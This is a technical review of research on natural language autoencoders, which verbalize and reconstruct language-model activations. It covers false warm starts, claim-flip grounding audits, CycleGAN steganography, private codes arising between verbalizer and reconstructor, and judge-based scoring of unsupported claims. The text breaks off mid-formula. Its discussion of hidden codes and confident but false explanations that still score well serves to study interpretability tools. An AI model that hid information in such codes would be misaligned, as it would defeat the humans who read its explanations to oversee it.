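The false-start run could have caught up by learning to produce true descriptions. To check, Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 unseen passages into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the passage, because there is no record of what the model was computing to check it against. Average plausibility in the false-start run rose unevenly from 0.08% to 0.7%, so almost all of its claims were still implausible at the end. In the control run, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6%.

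The control's explanations were about eleven times as plausible as the others, but its FVE was only 0.02 higher. That gap may be noise, since a later run with ordinary descriptions finished at about 0.67. By the relabelling argument, a false code can in principle score as well as a true one. Here, ordinary training that started from false descriptions produced nearly the same score as the control, with explanations that were far less true. This was not a pure relabelling, because some true fragments remained.

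The decline in the control run is more worrying for ordinary NLAs, because nobody told Claude to write falsehoods for that run. Reinforcement learning raised the score while making the explanations less true. The two runs moved towards each other and might have met after more training, but probably at a level where nearly every claim is false.

The explanations look more alike than one would expect from their plausibility scores. One test passage, from a fitness blog, recommends manual resistance exercises after using a training machine, and breaks off in the middle of the word "exercise". The control's explanation describes marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly and disabled people. The false-start explanation describes a book of exercises for recovery programmes. Both quote the fragment "exer" and surround it with phrases that are not in the passage. A reader could learn from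 either one that the passage is about exercise and where it stops, but little else.

### How much the last words explain

Zhang and Turner suggest two ways mostly false text could score so well. One is that most of the score comes from a few true fragments, especially those about the last token.

*Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this with an analysis of Anthropic's NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Almost all of that NLA's explanations have three parts, which describe the kind of document, quote the surrounding text, and discuss the last token, in that order. Deleting the first two parts made the reconstruction only slightly worse, while deleting the third made it much worse. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA with a warm start that contained only the last paragraph of each ordinary description. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, compared with 0.70 after 780 for the control.

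False details may barely increase the reconstruction error. Denamganaï found that falsifying a claim by changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, when it already missed the true activation by 22 degrees. If the movement is at right angles to the existing error, as is likely for an unrelated direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, the squared error grows by only about half a percent. The increase is much larger only if the reconstruction moves in a particularly bad direction, such as directly away from the true activation, where the squared error grows by about 15%.

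The last word cannot fully explain the false-start pair's score, though. Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the correct ending, yet the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 with them after supervised training. It reached 0.61 with ordinary descriptions, which also dealt with the ending, so replacing true content with false content lowered FVE by 0.28 at that stage. During reinforcement learning, the false-start pair recovered most of this loss without becoming much more truthful. Some of the gain may have come from further training of the reconstructor, and some from the verbalizer learning to write text that suited the reconstructor.

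A paragraph about the last token also contains other information. In the fitness example, the control's final paragraph speculates about a routine that targets particular muscle contractions. The run that reached 0.67 therefore shows that the pair can do without the other two paragraphs, but not that naming the last word is enough. *Some observations about NLA explanations* also found that activations at whole words were easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation marks. This makes sense because a word such as "rhythmic" reveals much more than a comma does about what the model is likely representing.

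A simple baseline would measure the last token's contribution directly by predicting each activation as the average of all activations at the same token. If that gave an FVE close to 0.68, the false claims would add little to what the token already explains.

### Whether the false claims carry information

The other suggestion is that the false claims vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use. Claude's instructions made this likely, because they were to write falsehoods related to the passage. For example, Claude wrote a false history of textiles for a passage about a workshop on Latin American textiles.

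Zhang and Turner also mention the possibility that Claude might tend to invent particular falsehoods for particular subjects. The reconstructor could then infer the subject from a falsehood that seems arbitrary to a human reader. They compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model trained on number sequences written by another model acquires that model's preference for a particular animal, although the numbers seem unrelated to animals.

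The supervised stage provides a little evidence that the falsehoods are regular. The verbalizer's average loss was 1.43 on the false descriptions and 1.39 on the ordinary ones, which surprised Zhang and Turner. If the loss is in nats per token, the verbalizer gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 24% in the false descriptions and 25% in the ordinary ones. Falsehoods unrelated to the activation should have been harder to predict. But this evidence is weak because much of the loss comes from grammar and stock phrases, which are about equally predictable in both sets. In the deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the reconstructor relied more on related false claims than on unrelated ones, which also suggests that the falsehoods are regular.

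The kind of regularity the reconstructor uses matters to a human reader. A false history of textiles still reveals that the passage is about textiles. But if the claim about Portuguese villages had come to stand for something unrelated to Portugal or villages, it would be a private code that told a human reader nothing. Zhang and Turner's experiments cannot distinguish these two cases. Swapping the false claims between explanations that end in the same word would show whether the reconstructor uses the claims at all, and an independent reconstructor could show whether they help when read in their ordinary sense.

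Both suggestions are probably partly right. The last-paragraph run and the Gemma deletions are strong evidence that the text about the ending accounts for much of the score. The evidence that the false claims carry information is mostly indirect, and a shared theme is enough to explain it, so there is no need yet to suppose that this NLA had developed a private code.

### A warm start that only quotes

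A reader of the study asked what would happen if the warm start used the passage's own closing words instead of Claude's guesses. A follow-up experiment in the comments taught the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of each passage.

After supervised training, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the exact 64 tokens, higher than any finished NLA. But the verbalizer recovered those tokens very poorly from the activation, and the full round trip reached only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new baseline that used ordinary descriptions. After reinforcement learning, the quoting NLA reached 0.67, indistinguishable from the baseline's final score.

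| Text used for the warm start | Reconstructor's FVE on that text after supervised training | Final FVE of the NLA | Final plausibility of its claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Last paragraph of ordinary descriptions | Not reported | 0.67 | Not reported |
| Last 64 tokens of the passage | 0.81 | 0.67 | Not reported |

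The finished verbalizer mostly made up text instead of quoting the passage. For a passage about a web development company warning a television network about another developer, it wrote what reads like a customer's account of searching for a web developer. The subject was roughly right and the details were invented, but the text ended on the same word as the passage, "a". For a speech by Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote about friendship instead, in a suitably archaic style, and ended with the same phrase as the speech, "it will be better for".

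Accurate text scored 0.81, higher than any of these NLAs achieved. The verbalizer could not produce that text, either because the activation does not retain the exact words or because the verbalizer never learned to read them out. Reinforcement learning instead produced inaccurate text that scored as well as the usual explanations. The follow-up was a quick experiment, and its author expressed low confidence in the results, but the endings are consistent with the Gemma deletions.

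### How far the results extend

All of these runs used one small and fairly old model, with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Larger NLAs can be much more truthful. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner cite plausibility rates of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details, at an FVE of only 0.61. Those rates came from a different judge, so they are not directly comparable with 7.6%, but the gap is large. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes the published Claude explanations as much better than those from open models, and suggests that more capable verbalizers and a different reinforcement learning algorithm may be responsible. Nobody has repeated the initial training on false descriptions with a model of that size.

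The plausibility scores also depend on a single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave no credit to nonsense and skipped claims it could not assess. A stricter or more lenient judge would give different percentages. But the low score for ordinary training does not seem specific to this judge. Lek and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to check Anthropic's own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 92.6% of its claims.

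The false descriptions used for the warm start were also less false than intended, because Claude kept quoting the correct final words. The verbalizer therefore began reinforcement learning with an accurate way of describing the part of the passage that seems to matter most to the score. The score of 0.68 shows that an NLA can score well when almost everything around those words is false, but not that it could do equally well if the warm start had taught it to get the final words wrong too.

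## Flipping claims one at a time: missing details and private codes

In 2017, researchers found that two image networks trained on a similar round trip had learned to hide one picture inside another. The networks were part of CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without matching examples. One network draws a map from a photograph, and the other draws a photograph from that map. Training rewards them when the rebuilt photograph resembles the original. Two more networks, called discriminators, push the generated images to look like real maps and photographs. Ideally, the map's roads, parks and buildings would carry the information needed to rebuild the photograph.

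### A photograph hidden in a map

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The photographs it rebuilt from its generated maps were nearly identical to the originals, including details that the maps didn't show. For example, one photograph had black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the rebuilt photograph.

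An ordinary map can't hold that much information. Photographs that differ only in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree can fit the same map, but the loss penalizes any difference from the particular photograph that the map came from. Chu and colleagues suspected that the extra information was in a pattern too faint to see. When they amplified the contrast, areas of the generated map that had looked plain showed fine variation that a real map did not have.

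They then damaged the map and measured the effect on the reconstructed photograph. Random noise of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did much less harm. Most of the photograph was therefore stored in the faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the shapes a person would read as a map.

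The pattern also recorded particular objects. The researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in two places, noted how each edit changed the generated map, and added both changes to the original map. The photograph rebuilt from this edited map contained both trees.

Both networks contributed to the hiding. By adding a faint pattern to almost any map, the researchers could make the second network draw any photograph they chose. As training went on, fainter patterns were enough, because the second network was becoming more sensitive to them, much as an NLA's reconstructor adapts to its verbalizer.

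*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) studied CycleGAN on frames from a video game. The "map" was a diagram in which each colour stood for a category, such as road, building or vegetation. In one example, the diagram labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet CycleGAN rebuilt the car perfectly. To measure how much the system relied on hidden information, the researchers changed every pixel in the diagram to the nearest permitted colour and checked how much worse the reconstruction became.

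Adding noise to the diagrams during training reduced this measure of hidden information by about two thirds. But the average accuracy of the labels rose only from 22.6% to 24.0%, compared with 40.4% for a system trained on matching pairs. Hidden information remained a practical problem for years. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a filter that removes high-frequency patterns from CycleGAN-generated microscope images of cell nuclei.

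Like the JPEG test, the rewriting tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on NLA explanations are good at finding information hidden beneath the visible content. But a wrong label or a false name is part of the visible content, so a researcher has to change the claim itself to find out whether a reconstructor depends on it.

### Flipping a claim

Dingeto does this with what he calls a flip, a minimal edit that changes one claim to a different value and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. An explanation might place a story in a market, for example, and the flip would move it to a harbour. The reconstructor then processes both versions. If r(z) is the reconstruction score of the explanation z, the grounding of a claim c is

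Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

The claim counts as grounded if this drop is larger than a chosen threshold. The score is Dingeto's rescaled cosine, and he reports results for thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10.

The size of the drop depends partly on the replacement. In a separate experiment on a small pretrained model, replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173 on average, while replacing it with the best-scoring false word lowered it by only 0.022. A flip measures whether the reconstructor distinguishes between two particular values, so with a threshold of 0.05, the same claim could look grounded or ungrounded depending on which false word the editor chose.

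An edit that changes too much causes a larger error in the opposite direction. If an editor asked to change a date also rewrites the sentence around it, the score may fall because the sentence lost other information, and the drop will be wrongly attributed to the date. Dingeto therefore checked whether each edit had changed exactly one claim. Edits by a proprietary model passed only 68.4% of the time, and most failures were oversized edits, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold.

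Edits by Gemma-4-12B, an open model, passed 99.3% of the time, so he used that model for the main audit and discarded the edits that failed. He also withdrew several figures from an earlier experiment after finding that about a third of the edits behind them were contaminated. Another test takes less compute because it replaces the words of a claim with neutral filler instead of an invented alternative. It agreed almost perfectly with the valid flips about which claims were grounded.

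### Few grounded details in a released verbalizer

Dingeto first audited Anthropic's released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The NLA's explanations reconstructed the activations with a score of 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the explanations, and he flipped each one.

| Drop needed to count as grounded | Share of claims | Approximate number of claims | 95% interval |
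|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 64 | 3.2–5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 32 | 1.5–2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 24 | 1.0–2.2% |

Random variation is unlikely to explain the few grounded claims, because 95% of flips that should have had no effect moved the score by less than 0.017, which is below the lowest threshold. Training the verbalizer with a reward for grounding did not raise the shares of grounded claims.

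If almost no detail matters to the reconstruction, something else must produce the score of 0.84, so Dingeto altered whole explanations to find it. Paraphrasing them lowered the score to 0.75, and covering only function words such as "the" and "of" lowered it to 0.72. Shuffling the words lowered it to 0.32, and covering the content words lowered it to 0.04, close to chance. The score therefore depends on what the explanation is about and very little on how it is worded.

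This is compatible with the results of the flips because many words in an explanation indicate the same subject. An explanation of a passage about a royal court might mention a king, a minister, an arrest and a chronicle. The other words still indicate the subject if the king's name is changed, but covering every word removes all the information about it. Dingeto calls this overall meaning the "gist".

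When the reconstructor was given the beginning of the passage instead of the explanation, the score was only 0.27, so it wasn't simply responding to words from the passage. Part of the difference arises because the reconstructor was trained on explanation-style text, but Dingeto judges that this accounts for less than half.

### Why 2% is a lower bound

Some claims that matter to the reconstruction probably go undetected. Dingeto tested the method's sensitivity on information he knew was in the activation. He appended possible topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction score, which recovered the right topic only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded details at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This estimate is rough, because specific details may be harder to detect than topics.

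Repetition can also hide grounding. If an explanation names the same king twice, or names him and mentions his reign, the reconstructor can still use one mention when the other is flipped. The claim then looks ungrounded even though the name matters to the reconstruction.

A single detail may also account for too small a part of the activation to reach the threshold. Denamganaï's one-token falsifications moved the reconstruction so little that they would lower the cosine by only about 0.01, even in the worst direction. Dingeto subtracts the average activation before computing cosines, which makes such movements look larger, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. But the calculation shows how a reconstructor could respond to a detail too weakly for it to count as grounded.

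These problems make the exact percentage uncertain. The contrast between gist and detail is better supported, because it also appears when no explanation is involved.

### Are the details missing from the activation?

Dingeto thinks that the details are mostly missing from the activation. This would explain how the verbalizer can score high with so few grounded details without fooling the metric. If an activation consists largely of gist, the score of 0.84 is accurate about the vector, but it would be a mistake to credit any of it to the details, as with the random names in the invented example of the kings.

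His main evidence comes from linear probes that read the activations directly. The probes scored about 6% on specific facts and about 18% on gist, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Averaging the activations over many positions raised the gist score to about 50%. The score for specific facts stayed the same at every layer from 16 to 27 and at every earlier position he tried.

He also looked for the missing details by applying the model's own output layer to intermediate activations. For the 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token, he checked whether that token ranked in the top 50. It did 0.6% of the time at the layer that the verbalizer reads and 10.1% of the time at layer 27. Some details therefore become readable in later layers, as the model computes its next word, but neither method recovered most of them at any layer.

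One activation probably lacks most of these facts because a language model can look back at earlier positions for a name or a date, so there is little need to copy every detail into the vector at the current token. The verbalizer receives only that vector. If its warm start trained it to state details confidently, it will keep supplying them whether or not the vector contains them.

Sampling several explanations did not help much. When an external judge chose the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. The right details may not have been available to the verbalizer, but the same result would occur if the activation contained them and the verbalizer had never learned to extract them.

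The linear probes leave the same possibility open. There is also direct evidence from another model that training can make a verbalizer omit information it had been able to read. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training. One test measured whether an explanation mentioned a plausible technique for solving a maths problem, and another measured whether it revealed the historical period of a book. Performance on both improved early and then declined, while the reconstruction score kept rising.

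The target model was frozen, so its activations could not have lost the information. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced it with something more useful for reconstruction. They also found that, on six models trained to keep a secret word, their NLA named the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer it had been trained to read.

Dingeto's explanation probably holds for many of the names and numbers in the Qwen2.5-7B explanations, because his probes could barely recover such facts at any layer. But it shouldn't be extended to everything an NLA fails to mention. For example, the historical period of a book is a broad property of the text, and an activation can encode it even if training does little to reward the verbalizer for reporting it.

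A false detail can work as a code only if the reconstructor depends on it, and in that case flipping it should lower the score. There were few grounded claims in the audit, which is evidence that this verbalizer doesn't widely use false details as a code, although the low sensitivity of the flips weakens this evidence.

### Private codes in invented stories

Dingeto built a synthetic sandbox to study private codes in a setting where the facts are known exactly. A program writes short stories by filling the slots in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, all chosen at random from short lists. A second kind of story is set in a marketplace and has a customer, a shop, an item, a payment and an outcome. He trained small language models from scratch on 120,000 stories, then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor to describe their activations.

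The researcher reads each activation partway through the story. In the first kind of story, the name, place and object have appeared by then, but the activity and ending have not. The program chooses the activity and ending at random, so the activation can't contain them. It can contain the name, which the model will need again later, and perhaps traces of the place and object.

The warm start used descriptions of the whole story, so the verbalizer learned to fill every slot, including those it could not infer. Dingeto then trained the pair with a simpler method than GRPO. The verbalizer wrote several explanations for each activation and learned from those with the best reconstruction scores.

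All the resulting pairs scored between 0.71 and 0.86, and all their verbalizers stated every fact confidently, whether or not it was true. Probes could read one slot perfectly, but the share of explanations that stated it correctly ranged from 44% to 96% between runs. In the marketplace stories, probes could read some slots with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated those slots correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. In these cases, the activation contained the information, but the verbalizer failed to report it truthfully.

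Many of the false statements still mattered to the reconstruction. The pair developed private codes in all five runs of ordinary training, three with the first kind of story and two with marketplaces. In the slots that held codes, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. A gap of 0.80 means that at least 80% of the claims in that slot were grounded but false.

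For example, in one story Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later she juggled and found a bead. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, then painted and found a shell. This explanation scored 0.94. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, even though "market" was wrong.

A claim can be grounded or ungrounded, and true or false, which gives four cases. The example of a grounded and true claim comes from a different pair's explanation of the same story. That pair's target model was trained with a method called RECAP to keep the story's facts readable, and no private codes appeared in any run with such models.

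| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "forest", from the pair with the RECAP-trained target model. Flipping it lowers the score by 0.32. | "market", when Mia was in a forest. Flipping it lowers the score by 0.10. |
| **Not grounded** | "Mia", from the ordinary pair. Flipping it lowers the score by only 0.01. | "shell", when Mia found a bead. Flipping it has no effect. |

Only "forest" is faithful in Dingeto's sense. "Mia" is correct, but the reconstructor hardly uses it, so the high score is no evidence for it. A claim can also be true by luck without being grounded in the activation. The pair with the RECAP-trained target model produced the correct claim that Mia juggled, but the activation came from a point before the story mentioned juggling. With eight possible activities, a guess will be right about one time in eight.

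"Market" is the dangerous case because a reader who flipped it would find that the reconstruction depends on it, and might take this as evidence that Mia was at a market. Šekrst and Geld argue that a clause gets credit in reconstruction for where it moves the vector, whatever the clause asserts, and "market" got its credit this way.

### A code about something the activation cannot contain

In the marketplace stories, one of the codes was in the verbalizer's statement about a fact the story had not yet mentioned. The reconstructor depended on this statement even though nothing in the activation could have settled the fact. Similarly, in the Mia example, flipping "paint" caused the explanation's largest drop, 0.14, even though the activation could not have held information about what Mia would do later.

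This is possible because the verbalizer can use the word to convey something else. Suppose it tends to write "paint" when the activation indicates a forest and "sing" when it indicates a harbour. The reconstructor can then learn to infer the place from the activity. The first kind of story has eight activities and eight endings, which form 64 combinations. The verbalizer can use all of them as signals because there is no true information to report in either slot.

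The warm start creates this opportunity by teaching the verbalizer to fill slots whose values it can't know. If it had learned to leave them blank, those slots would contain no words to reuse, although codes could still form in the other slots. Real NLA explanations aren't confined to a template, but their warm start teaches a similar habit because Claude's descriptions can include details that the activation doesn't contain.

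This can happen without either model being deceptive. A verbalizer that can't reliably read the place may at first confuse forests with markets. If it does so consistently, the reconstructor can learn to correct for the mistake. After that, switching to the right word won't increase the verbalizer's reward unless the reconstructor changes too.

### Changing the reconstructor

A false claim can be grounded without being a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "wood" for a passage about a jungle. The claim is false, but any reconstructor that understands English might do better with "wood" than with "harbour". Flipping the claim would then lower the score because "wood" is close to the truth, even if the verbalizer and its reconstructor share no convention.

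To distinguish these cases, Dingeto repeated the flips with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the audited pair's output. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded.

As with the swapped names of the kings, an independent reconstructor takes "market" literally, so its reconstruction points towards the wrong place. Flipping "market" to "harbour" replaces one wrong place with another, which on average makes the reconstruction no worse. Flipping "forest" does make it worse when the story is set in a forest, because the right place is replaced with a wrong one. The grounding that remained in the coded slots may come largely from claims in them that happened to be true.

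Explanations from ordinary runs also scored 0.17 to 0.38 lower overall with the independent reconstructor than with their own. This drop alone would not prove that a code exists, because the independent reconstructor might be worse at its task. But a worse reconstructor should also respond less to true claims, and this one did not.

The independent reconstructor might also have shared a convention from the story template. Dingeto therefore trained another one on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different slot order, keeping only the slot words the same. Over three runs, its results were within about 0.05 of the earlier ones, so the codes were evidently specific to each pair and did not come from the template.

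### Why paraphrasing does not expose these codes

A paraphrase of the Mia explanation might change "at the market" to "in the marketplace". This keeps the false location, as it would keep a king's swapped name, so the pair's own reconstructor can probably still decode it and the score will hardly change.

Dingeto ran his paraphrase tests on the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, not on the sandbox codes, so this argument rests on how the codes work, not on an experiment. In the sandbox, an unfamiliar synonym might confuse a reconstructor that has only seen a short list of places. But replacing a true "forest" with "woods" would confuse it just as much as replacing a false "market" with "bazaar", so a drop in the score wouldn't identify the code.

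CycleGAN provides a visible parallel. Bashkirova and colleagues reduced its hidden pattern with another defence, an extra network that compares the original image with its reconstruction and guesses which is fake. But when given a white and green truck, a combination missing from its training data, the system labelled the white parts as building and the green parts as vegetation. These false labels still distinguished the two colours, so the image rebuilt from them looked roughly like the truck. Replacing every pixel with the nearest permitted colour would not remove such labels, because they already use permitted colours.

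The researchers checked the accuracy of the translations with a separate network trained on matching pairs of images and diagrams. This network plays a similar role to the independent reconstructor because it learned what the labels mean from correct examples rather than from the system under test.

### From the sandbox to real text

The sandbox shows that private codes can arise in ordinary reconstruction training without any reward for secrecy. It doesn't show how common they are in large NLAs, because the target models were tiny, the stories had only five facts, and there were only five ordinary runs.

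In a further experiment, closer to real conditions, Dingeto trained a verbalizer and reconstructor on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. The verbalizer stated which words had occurred in the preceding passage. Only 6% of the words it stated had occurred there, but 48% were grounded at the lowest threshold and 29% at the middle one. This looks like the pattern in the sandbox. However, he measured grounding only with the pair's own reconstructor, so some of the grounded words may have been near misses rather than codes. The pair also performed poorly, with an average score of 0.19.

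For a large NLA, the main difficulty is finding an independent reconstructor. In the sandbox, a program supplies correct descriptions to train it on, but none exist for real activations. Descriptions written from the source text, like those in the usual warm start, could teach a reconstructor the ordinary meaning of most words but perhaps little about fine details. So an auditor would need to confirm that the reconstructor still responds to claims known to be true before treating a lack of response to another claim as a sign of a private code.

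A second reconstructor may also be only partly independent of the first. If both start as copies of the target model, they inherit the same associations between words and activations. Both may then rely on an association that misleads a human reader, and replacing one reconstructor with the other would not reveal it. Starting the second from a different language model would reduce this risk.

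## Three open models: usefulness and unsupported claims rise together

An explanation can help a reader answer questions about a passage even when most of its statements are false. A single quality score would hide this, so Lek and colleagues scored usefulness, support in the source text and writing separately. They tracked all three scores during the training of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open multilingual model. Usefulness rose, but so did the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults. When they changed the reward to cover more of what a text conveys, the explanations stayed about as useful and deteriorated much less.

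The runs used the settings in Anthropic's released code and lasted about 1,600 updates, with an evaluation every 100. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote the warm-start descriptions instead of Claude.

### Three judges

The same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acts as all three judges, but it receives different material for each job.

| Judge | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The explanation, a question and the possible answers | Chooses an answer |
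| Source support | The explanation and the source text up to the activation | Labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported |
| Writing | The explanation only | Lists faults in clarity, coherence and economy |

The usefulness judge does not see the passage, because otherwise it could answer from the passage and ignore the explanation. The support judge needs the passage because a false claim can look reasonable without it. The writing judge does not see the passage, so it does not mark down a well-written explanation for being false.

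The usefulness judge does three kinds of task. In twelve classification tasks, it identifies properties of the source text, such as its topic, its tense or whether a particular name occurs in it. In another task, it picks the true continuation of a document from ten candidates. In the last, it predicts whether the target model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification.

The support judge must quote the source for every claim it labels as supported or contradicted. It skips predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, since neither can be checked against the passage. Lek and colleagues define "assertion risk" as the share of assessed claims that are contradicted or unsupported. They also measure how much of the explanation's text these claims take up.

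One source reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The Qwen explanation gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The support judge marks these names as contradicted, and the writing judge flags them as inconsistent with one another. But "Gellell" and "Ellzell" both resemble "Grizzell", so the false names may still give the reconstructor some information about the true one.

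### Alice, Bob and the book

An explanation that conveys only the topic could still do well on many of these questions. Lek and colleagues therefore compare each explanation with a hard negative, the explanation of a closely related source with a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different for each.

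If y is the correct answer, the hard-negative separation is

S = ln [p(y | matching explanation) / p(y | hard-negative explanation)]

where p is the probability that the usefulness judge gives to that answer. If both explanations say only that someone lent a book, the two probabilities are equal and S is 0. If the judge gives "Alice" 80% after reading the explanation of Alice's sentence and 20% after reading the explanation of Bob's, S is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

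The researchers made 658 pairs of similarly worded sources and wrote a question for each pair that the two sources answer differently. During training, average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats, depending on the model. Each source is the other's hard negative and there are only two answers, so average separation equals the judge's average log-odds for the right answer. These values correspond to odds of about 2:1 to 3:1 at the start of training and 3:1 to 11:1 at the end.

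Lek and colleagues also split the separation into two parts. The benefit of reading the matching explanation instead of none rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats. The harm done by reading the hard negative rose much more, from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats. Better explanations should increase this harm, so its larger rise need not mean that explanations became better at misleading the judge than at informing it. The judge is at chance without an explanation, so the benefit can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the harm has no upper limit. A judge that correctly and confidently concludes from the other explanation that Bob lent the book will give "Alice" a very low probability.

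This is good evidence that the explanations convey more than the topic. But each pair tests only one distinction, and an explanation can get that distinction right while everything else in it is false. Denamganaï uses a more demanding test that compares an explanation with a copy in which one claim has been falsified.

### Rising together

As FVE rose, so did a "confabulation index". If R is the assertion risk and D the number of writing faults per explanation, the index after t updates is

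I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

It starts at 1. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

Despite its name, the index probably reflects writing faults more than confabulation. Assertion risk was already high after the warm start and rose by at most 11 percentage points, or about a sixth. Writing faults roughly doubled or more, rising by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation to about 1.5. Assertion risk did rise when measured separately, but the correlations alone would exaggerate how closely it followed FVE.

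Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring more confabulation. One reason to doubt that it does is that hard-negative separation levelled off after about 200 updates, so most of the later training added little to this kind of usefulness. On Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing saw every evaluation improve during the first 100 iterations, and the declines came later. Stopping earlier might preserve much of the usefulness and avoid some of the damage.

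Anthropic's released NLAs combine high usefulness with many unsupported claims too. Lek and colleagues ran the same judges on four of them.

| Target model | Classification accuracy | Correct continuation chosen | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Explanation text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
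| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

For Qwen, the judge picked the right continuation 98% of the time from explanations in which more than 90% of claims lacked support. This may be because the task requires very little detail. If the other nine continuations are about different subjects, a rough idea of the topic and the last few words will usually be enough.

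The assertion risks may be higher than they would be on ordinary documents. Lek and colleagues trained their NLAs on web documents of at least 128 tokens, but the support judge checks explanations of sources from the classification tasks, and some of those sources are very short. The sentence about Jonn Hart has twelve words, while an explanation can have 150 tokens. A verbalizer trained on long documents will soon run out of true claims to make about such a sentence. The false names are still errors, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often an NLA would be wrong about a long transcript.

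### What a single guess leaves out

Lek and colleagues also identify a limit of the reconstruction reward that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. It follows from the formula for the lowest expected loss of a text, 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that lead the verbalizer to write it. To derive the formula, let H be one of these activations, chosen at random. The reconstructor sees only the text, so it has to make the same guess u for all of them. Since H and u both have length one, the expected loss is

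E‖H − u‖² = E‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 u·μ = 2 − 2 u·μ

The product u·μ reaches its maximum, ‖μ‖, when u points in the same direction as μ. A detail that rules out some possible activations but leaves μ unchanged therefore adds no reward.

In their example, four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down in a plane. An explanation can narrow these down in several ways.

| Explanation | Activations still possible | Average | Lowest expected loss |
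|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right, left, up, down | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (½, ½) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" both rule out half the possibilities, so each conveys one bit of information. But "right or up" removes most of the loss, while "horizontal" removes none because right and left cancel.

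Real activations will rarely cancel so exactly. More often, a true detail probably moves the average only slightly and so raises the reward only slightly. This could explain why explanations omit such details, but it doesn't explain why unsupported claims become more common.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, keeps the verbalizer but gives the reconstructor a different task. Instead of guessing the activation from the text alone, it receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to work out what the noise is. Image generators known as diffusion models learn from the same kind of task. A training step works as follows:

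1. The verbalizer writes a group of explanations for an activation, as in ordinary NLA training.
2. The software rescales the activation to x and mixes it with random noise ε, giving x_t = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1. A large b means that little of the activation remains visible.
3. The reconstructor receives x_t, the noise level and one explanation. It predicts a combination of signal and noise called the velocity, v = a·ε − b·x. Because b·x_t + a·v = ε, this prediction also gives an estimate of the noise, written ε̂.
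4. The software repeats this across noise levels and adds up the errors. The explanation earns a higher reward if the total error is smaller.
5. Both models update on these explanations, with the usual KL penalty on the verbalizer.

With noise levels indexed by λ = ln(a²/b²), the reward is

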